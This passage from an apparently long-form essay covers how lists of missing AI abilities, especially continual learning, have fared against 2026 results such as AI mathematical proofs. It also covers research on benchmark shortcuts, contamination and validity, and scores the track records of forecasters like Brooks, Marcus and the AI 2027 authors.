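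Developers have mostly avoided both problems by training a new network from scratch on old and new data together. This removes the need for continual learning as long as a developer can afford the training and users can wait for the next model, but it doesn't help a user who wants the current model to remember a mistake it made a few days ago.

### The saxophone student

In a 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models' failure to accumulate learning was a large part of why companies were not getting humanlike work out of them. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10. He argued that a new human editor might start out no better but would notice small mistakes and learn what the audience likes, while the model would be no better after six months than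 on the first day.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. After Patel rewrote a few of their paragraphs, models did pick up Patel's preferences, but they lost this knowledge when the session ended.

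Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Progress after that could be very fast, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. A thousand copies each working for one day would together gain almost three years of experience.

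Two replies disputed parts of this. One of the people who wrote the scenario "AI 2027" agreed about the gap but expected AI to close it by the end of 2028, because AI would be speeding up AI research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also expected the most dramatic changes around 2032, but doubted that people learn on the job in a fundamentally different way from machines. He argued that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree. He also thought ordinary retraining on examples would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that for most useful work something other than learning on the job was holding models back.

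By November 2026, Patel's forecast had changed to much the same one as the first reply's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reasons were the speed of AI's progress in mathematics and signs that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

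In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, Patel still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". Patel had earlier thought it implausible that AI systems without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build that ability, but now expected narrow skill at AI research to be enough, because researchers can measure whether a new method works.

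It is less certain whether they can measure this ability. A program can quickly calculate a model's error in predicting text, but nobody can quickly find out what a model would learn in six months at a job. Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra already mastered such games about as efficiently as people when it could keep its earlier reasoning, but Patel still could not use GPT-6 as an editor.

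### Longer contexts, notes and slower weights

The simplest substitute for learning on the job is to keep everything in the prompt, where the model can use it through in-context learning. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, and a job produces 10,000 words of drafts, instructions and corrections a day. The context fills up after 75 working days. Long before that, each reply may become slow and expensive, because the model has to take account of all the earlier text.

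The model can also write a summary and continue from that. Patel complained that summaries leave out reasons. The programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes help with this, and they helped a great deal in ARC-AGI-3. But notes work best for things people can put into words, such as a client's dislike of exclamation marks. It is less clear that they could capture an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long.

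Google researchers proposed a third approach in *Nested Learning* (2025). When an ordinary language model is in use, its attention mechanism takes in each new token immediately, while its weights never change. Nested Learning treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, and adds blocks of weights that keep changing at speeds in between. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. The faster block could then hold what a user has just said, and the slower one what the user says every week.

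The paper describes a new model of this kind, called Hope, and a way to adapt an existing model so that it can keep learning. Its memory tests include finding facts in long texts and answering questions about medical records and research papers. These tests are useful, but a long document contains much less information than a person takes in during a year in an office, and a model can answer questions about a document without getting any better at a job.

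Memories that rewrite themselves can also become unstable. If each update makes an existing error 1 percent larger, the error is about 21,000 times as large after a thousand updates. *VisionHOPE* (2026) limits the size of each update and proves that the updates then cannot enlarge a difference between two states of the memory. This removes one obstacle to running such a system for a long time, though VisionHOPE applies the approach to image processing.

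Sutton, who worked on continual backpropagation with Dohare, wants to go much further. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue for agents that never stop learning. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. Sutton says the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because all learning is continual. He also says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed reject training on synthetic data as "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can have only an approximate model of it and must keep correcting that model.

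The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't settle where the corrections have to be stored. A model with fixed weights can read today's prices, and its developer can replace it in a few months. Agents that learn continually would have the advantage where the facts they need are too numerous or too local for anyone to write down, as in Patel's example of an editor.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments offer little evidence for this, since they measured whether networks could still learn new tasks, and in one of the main experiments the researchers kept training the network on the old material. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

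### New proofs and old concepts

Russell's sense of cumulative learning is harder to test, but AI's mathematical results of 2026 provide some evidence. Some were counterexamples. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n dots in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n, and an OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than this allows. AI also produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions made of polynomials, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The conjecture says that if a certain determinant of the function's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function undoes it. A mathematician can refute this with a single function by calculating that its determinant is a nonzero constant and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

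A counterexample answers a question that someone else asked, in terms that already existed, even if finding it takes great ingenuity. Patel says the idea of topology or group theory matters far more to mathematics than the exact number of unit distances. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway, a question about the equations of fluid flow that took an OpenAI system 88 hours in September.

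The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test, because mathematicians had been trying existing ideas on the problem since 1859. The hypothesis implies that a known formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, developed with Claude over about six weeks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

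Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge explains where the ideas came from. The argument derives from Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on multiplicity, which derivatives can detect. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at x = 2, and its first two derivatives are zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method has no obvious counterpart for them.

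Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and found the right setting for the real problem. Those ideas led Alpöge and Claude to try chains of "theta lifts", operations that carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. Each lift played part of the role of multiplicity. Claude itself suggested using √X links for a sum of length X, or a thousand links for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

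By this account, the proof recombines old concepts and adds new ideas. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, but nobody had used the lifts in this way. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so an outside opinion is useful. Scientific American quotes one on an earlier Claude result about the distribution of primes. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

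A new idea within a proof is a smaller advance than a new concept like the group, which mathematicians now use on problems its inventors never considered. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed with Patel how to recognise a new unifying concept in a mass of AI output, and how AI makes papers "richer and broader, but not deeper". In another interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, considered the problem that the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to become clear. If so, the training that produced reasoning models can't easily teach a model to make such breakthroughs, because it depends on checking answers quickly. But very few human mathematicians have founded a field, so a human-level AI would not need to do it often.

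The Riemann proof is also hard to judge because there was no readable version when it came out. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages and was, in Alpöge's words, an "unreadable travesty of slop". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators soon cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, and that readable explanations were beginning to appear. Until mathematicians have worked through these explanations, it will be difficult to say which of the proof's ideas are useful elsewhere.

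The work did accumulate in one sense. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on October 6, and within six weeks Alpöge and Claude had the full proof. Claude didn't need to store the intermediate results in its weights, because it could read them. Human science also accumulates largely in writing, so physicists can use Newton's laws without rediscovering them. Written memory may therefore be a much better substitute for continual learning in mathematics than in playing the saxophone.

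## Passing a test and having the ability

A program could check the Riemann proof, so nobody had to ask whether it only looked like a proof. Most entries on the lists have no such check, so researchers rely on proxy tests, which are benchmarks that stand in for an ability they cannot measure directly. A model can pass a proxy test without having the ability, or fail one despite having it.

### Choosing the sentence with "not"

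*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test of whether a machine can follow an argument. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the solver has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two assumptions are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do. The paper concluded that a program could not solve the test just by looking at which words occur.

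Two years later BERT got 77 percent right in its best run, against 80 percent for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claims or reasons. It still got up to 71 percent right, although there was no longer an argument to follow. One clue to the right answer was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of items. In those items, the assumption with "not" was correct 61 percent of the time. A program that used this clue and otherwise guessed would get 57 percent right, and BERT also used other clues.

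Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct. If the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, for example, the correct assumption is that the other search engines redirect to it. Each clue in the assumptions now appeared with the wrong answer as often as with the right one. BERT's best run fell to 53 percent and its average to 50, the same as guessing.

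This shows that BERT had not learned to follow arguments from 1,210 training examples, but it doesn't show that a network can't learn to. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tested later models on chains of statements in which each attacks the one before. The first statement should be accepted if the chain has an odd number of statements and rejected if it has an even number. GPT-4o tended to accept the first statement regardless, so it did fairly well on odd chains of up to 25 statements and badly on even chains of four or more. The reasoning model o1-preview got every chain right, though these arguments are much simpler than the one about Google.

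### Same words, different meaning

A model can also learn a rule that works for most examples of a task but is wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied how models judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples fitted that assumption and only 261 contradicted it.

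"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether a network judges that one sentence implies another just because they share words. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced." BERT got 84 percent right on the standard test, but on the HANS sentences where such shortcuts give the wrong answer, BERT and three other networks mostly scored below 10 percent. Guessing would get about 50 percent, so scores this low are strong evidence that the networks relied on shortcuts. Crowd workers got 77 percent of these sentences right. BERT always judged that "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge."

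The failures came mostly from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, the networks generally did very well on HANS, and BERT also improved on some types of sentence that the new examples left out. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that scaling also helped on HANS and similar tests. Scores on the ordinary test revealed little about the problem. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that copies of BERT with similar scores on that test got anywhere from 5 to 55 percent right on one category of HANS.

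### Questions the model has already seen

Language models train on much of the public internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) examined how much this affected scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept them private. The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones.

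Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests they had memorised some of that text. The leading models of the time did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated its score but did not account for most of it.

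Some newer models have memorised far more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have had only the first stage of training. After solving one problem from the programming test HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with the official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, compared with 9 percent for a DeepSeek model. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69 and it dropped from first place to last. That penalty is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, though it also misses anything a model has memorised but does not recite.

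Leading models show signs of the same problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed a hidden part of a question more often in existing benchmarks than in newly generated ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A failed test can be just as misleading. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Apple's study of how reasoning models fail as puzzles get larger, is a partial example. One of its puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 or 255 moves, and did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. In a river-crossing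 puzzle about actors and their agents, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) quantified the critics' objections that some puzzles were impossible and some answers too long to write. The river puzzle has no solution when six or more pairs must cross in a boat that holds three. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that some of the models could write. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though in few trials.

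These objections explain only part of the collapse. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the token limit, but suggests that they cut their output short. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made their first wrong move with eight disks at around move 40. In a revised version, they removed the impossible river puzzles and the largest towers, and the collapse remained. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks, so a model might write one from memory.

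Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. On the Tower of Hanoi it still failed at around eight disks, even when it had to write only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer does not fully explain the failures.

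Much of what the models lacked was reliability. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right move wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without error. It didn't need a reasoning model, but people had divided the task into steps.

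Stronger models have also done better on their own. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable on river-crossing puzzles that other models often failed.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

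Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, even though small differences are often noise. If one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 84, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the second model may be no better.

Reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately, and the review may have missed important benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But its main criticism applies to gap lists. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they want people to be more careful about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Entries on gap lists are usually at least as broad as "reasoning", and the tests are much narrower.

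*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks: whether tests of the same ability give similar results, and whether tests of different abilities give different results. If models' scores on one common-sense test match their arithmetic scores more closely than their scores on other common-sense tests, the first test is probably not measuring common sense.

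### Moving the goalposts

When a machine passes a test and critics propose a harder one, others accuse them of redefining the ability because the machine has shown it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a related "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as an AI problem once a machine can do it without full intelligence. The critics reply that passing the test was never the same as having the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, was mainly a device in a philosophical argument and that people were wrong to treat it as a goal for AI.

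This dispute is easier to judge when a critic stated the criterion in advance. Hofstadter said in 2011 that programs would solve Winograd schemas without understanding them, so he was not changing his criterion if he remained unimpressed when they did. But Bender and Koller chose the question about the bear as a test in advance, and models now pass it. A critic can still fall back on their second claim, about meaning, but no answer from a model could refute that claim.

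In 2022, Marcus offered to bet that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. One was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The Fermat and finite simple groups projects did this for two of the most difficult proofs, though it is debatable whether that shows AI can do it for arbitrary proofs. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the robot results of 2026 fall well short.

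Critics changed the standard on the argument test after a model did well, and they were right to. Niven and Kao were still testing for the same ability, and they showed by experiment that BERT had scored well without it. A harder test is also fairer if people can pass it, and three linguists averaged 97 percent on HANS. A critic who demands a new test without showing what was wrong with the old one has a much weaker case.

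### Checking a pass

One way to check a good score is to change the questions, as PlanBench did by disguising its words. If a change reverses the correct answer, the model's answer should reverse too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate from 76 to 63 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 84 to 68 percent. Most of their ability therefore carried over, and the changed tasks may have been somewhat harder. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro did well at stacking blocks but less well when the same problem was presented in terms of a graph. Such drops should be compared with how far people's scores fall after the same change.

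An ability should also help with tasks the developers did not train for. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined models that developers had tuned for SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. These models did much better than their base models on SWE-bench, but generally no better on other programming tests.

The most direct check is whether a model can do real work. Lorenzo, Nicoletti and Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, collected 100 requests for changes to real software, written by practising engineers. The grading accounts for faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. Seven leading models attempted each task five times, and on 80 tasks no model earned full marks every time. This sounds worse than it is, because the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for current models, and because even a model that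 succeeds in 90 percent of attempts would get five out of five only 59 percent of the time. Such a model could save an engineer a lot of work, but someone would still have to check the results.

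## How well the lists forecast progress

Most gap lists give no dates, so it is hard to say when one has failed as a forecast. Russell, Brooks and Marcus also made predictions with deadlines, which are easier to score.

### Russell's pendulum

In 2022, Russell forecast a return within ten years to modules based on logic and probability. He wrote that "the pendulum will swing away from a reliance on end-to-end deep learning", in which one network does everything from raw data to answer. Deep learning would then mainly connect the modules to raw perception. He said that many in the field disagreed.

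The prediction has until 2032 to come true, but so far the field has moved the other way. Some of Russell's reasons were still sound. He argued that a system needs prior knowledge to generalise from a few examples. Language models do rely on prior knowledge, though he did not expect machines of that kind to have it. They get it from text and store it in their weights. He also saw enormous benefits in improving a system by giving it knowledge instead of training data. People now do this all the time, but they write the knowledge in a prompt in ordinary English.

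Another reason was that flagship deep learning projects such as self-driving cars might fail. General Motors did close its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, but Waymo, Russell's example of the modular approach, became the leading driverless taxi service. Language models had become the field's main project by then, so the trouble with cars had little effect on the field's direction.

Logic has returned in one important area, the mathematical proofs of 2026, which relied on Lean's formal checks. But language models wrote the proofs, so deep learning had a much larger role in them than Russell gave it.

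### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well" but that he was a little too optimistic overall.

Brooks has done best on robots. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none would routinely carry packages from a van into a house. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in mid-2026, he declared both predictions correct 18 months early because he had seen no solid demonstration of either ability. He did the same for his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025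 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

Most of Brooks's predictions give only the earliest year in which something could happen, so they stay correct however much later it happens. For example, he said that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, so the prediction would also have been right if he had said 2020. Brooks counts it as a hit and adds that the date was probably "wildly optimistic".

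Two of the AI predictions came close to the actual date. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps track of a long context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns no earlier than 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He also expected a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and expected it to be based on a paper that had already been published. He counts language models as that next big thing, since the transformer paper dates from June 2017, but says he had no idea what it would be. Counting them is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning.

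Brooks's biggest misses are in his essays from later in 2018, not in his tables of dated predictions. He thought that AI able to improve code or earn an MIT degree was very far off, but coding agents were in wide commercial use by 2025. The dated predictions are mostly about how quickly people deploy machines in streets and homes, which he has long experience of. He warns that research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change all move at different speeds. In the essays he tried to judge which abilities research would produce, and he did much worse at that.

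In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This prediction will be a good test of the dexterity item, which has held up best of those on his list.

### Marcus's deadlines

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he listed some things ordinary people do that he seriously doubted AI would manage by the same date. One was to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. He was right about this too, since even in March 2026 the best models made almost no progress on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Before the end of that year, GPT-6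 Astra had mastered those games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. They are simpler than most video games, but the result made Marcus's prediction look much weaker within a year of its deadline.

Marcus has also made bets with later deadlines. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered Musk the wager on whether AI could do five tasks by 2029. The Next Web (2022) published the tasks as things AI would still be unable to do. Besides cooking and converting proofs, the tasks are explaining the characters' motives in a film, answering questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

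At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a similar bet with Marcus, with an earlier deadline. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks, none of them physical, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. If AI had a 90 percent chance on each task, independently of the others, it would have a 93 percent chance of doing at least eight. At 85 percent per task, that falls to 82 percent.

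Three of the ten tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement". AI can miss only two of the ten, so it must do at least one of these three. The Riemann proof does not clearly count, since Alpöge guided it. Another task is again to formalise published proofs. It became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, and now requires success on 20 papers that rely mostly on theorems already in formal libraries. AI has formalised much longer proofs, which suggests that this task is within reach.

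Marcus also scores his own predictions each year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and he lists them in *Review of past predictions*. Some were specific, such as that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce. Others were that hallucinations, unreliability and "reasoning flubs" would persist in generative AI. Those would have been wrong only if developers had eliminated such errors within a year, which hardly anyone expected. He also admits to several earlier misses and says he was "flat out wrong about investors", who valued OpenAI at over $150 billion.

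At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that many would agree scaling had reached the point of diminishing returns. Progress in 2026 was faster than almost anyone had forecast. He could reply that he meant pure scaling of language models, and that much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and agents. But in 2025 he also called a forecast of rapid AI progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", and that forecast, by the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, turned out to be right.

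Marcus has a better claim to have been right about another prediction. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he recalls saying in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other fields. The proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing like either. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. The comparison seems too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the kind of models that worked on the proof also write software and answer medical questions.

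### Newer lists

Researchers kept writing lists after language models began to work. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) lists three main challenges for machines, which are to learn how the world works mostly by observing it, to reason and plan in ways that fit with training by gradual adjustment of weights, and to represent perceptions and plans at several levels of detail. The third is close to Russell's question about levels of action. LeCun proposed a system built around a world model that predicts abstract features of what comes next rather than every pixel. His forecast that no language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table does failed quickly. His emphasis on learning from observation looks better, since models in 2025 were bad at spotting impossible events on video.

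In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is weak evidence of when they expected it to arrive, because someone who expected the missing idea the following year could have given the same answer.

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned their list into a score. The paper's standard for AGI is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Each of ten broad abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, is worth up to 10 points.

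| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But the score for storing long-term memories, which is close to continual learning, was zero both times, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A system could reach 90 and still be unable to learn a job. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so a system that went from GPT-5's level in mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis would not gain a point.

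A month later Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. Sutskever had helped to start the deep learning boom and then led OpenAI's research as it scaled up. He thought models generalised far worse than people and that making them bigger would not be enough to fix this. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

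In 2018 Hassabis said that six to twelve big breakthroughs were missing, and by the end of 2025 he was saying perhaps one or two. If both counts were right, researchers had made between 4 and 11 breakthroughs in about seven and a half years, or one every 8 to 23 months. At that rate, the last one or two would take between 8 months and nearly four years. But he may instead have changed his mind about how many were needed in 2018.

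These lists are shorter than those of the 2010s and mostly omit language and common-sense questions. The main remaining items are learning from experience, generalising well and understanding the physical world. Patel, whose list had centred on learning from experience, moved his forecast earlier in 2026 although he thought that problem was still unsolved.

### Forecasts from trends

The main alternative to listing gaps is to measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, many of them numerical, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their six-month predictions as 6 to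 18 months would have done well.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

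Todd had been more optimistic than most about the first two but still guessed far too low. One mistake was doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. Another was misreading how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so if a score goes from 2 to 4 percent in one year, 8 percent is a better guess for the next year than 6 percent.

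Mathematics produced the largest error. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one 21 months later. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He otherwise relied on trends, but here he reasoned as the gap lists do, and this led to the worst miss of the set.

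Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and the size of the economy by now. Predicting what AI can do differs from predicting how fast people will use it, as Brooks's record also suggests.

Trend forecasts can be too fast or too slow. The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the pace it described, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The same team's next forecasting model was too slow. After three months, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed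 their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

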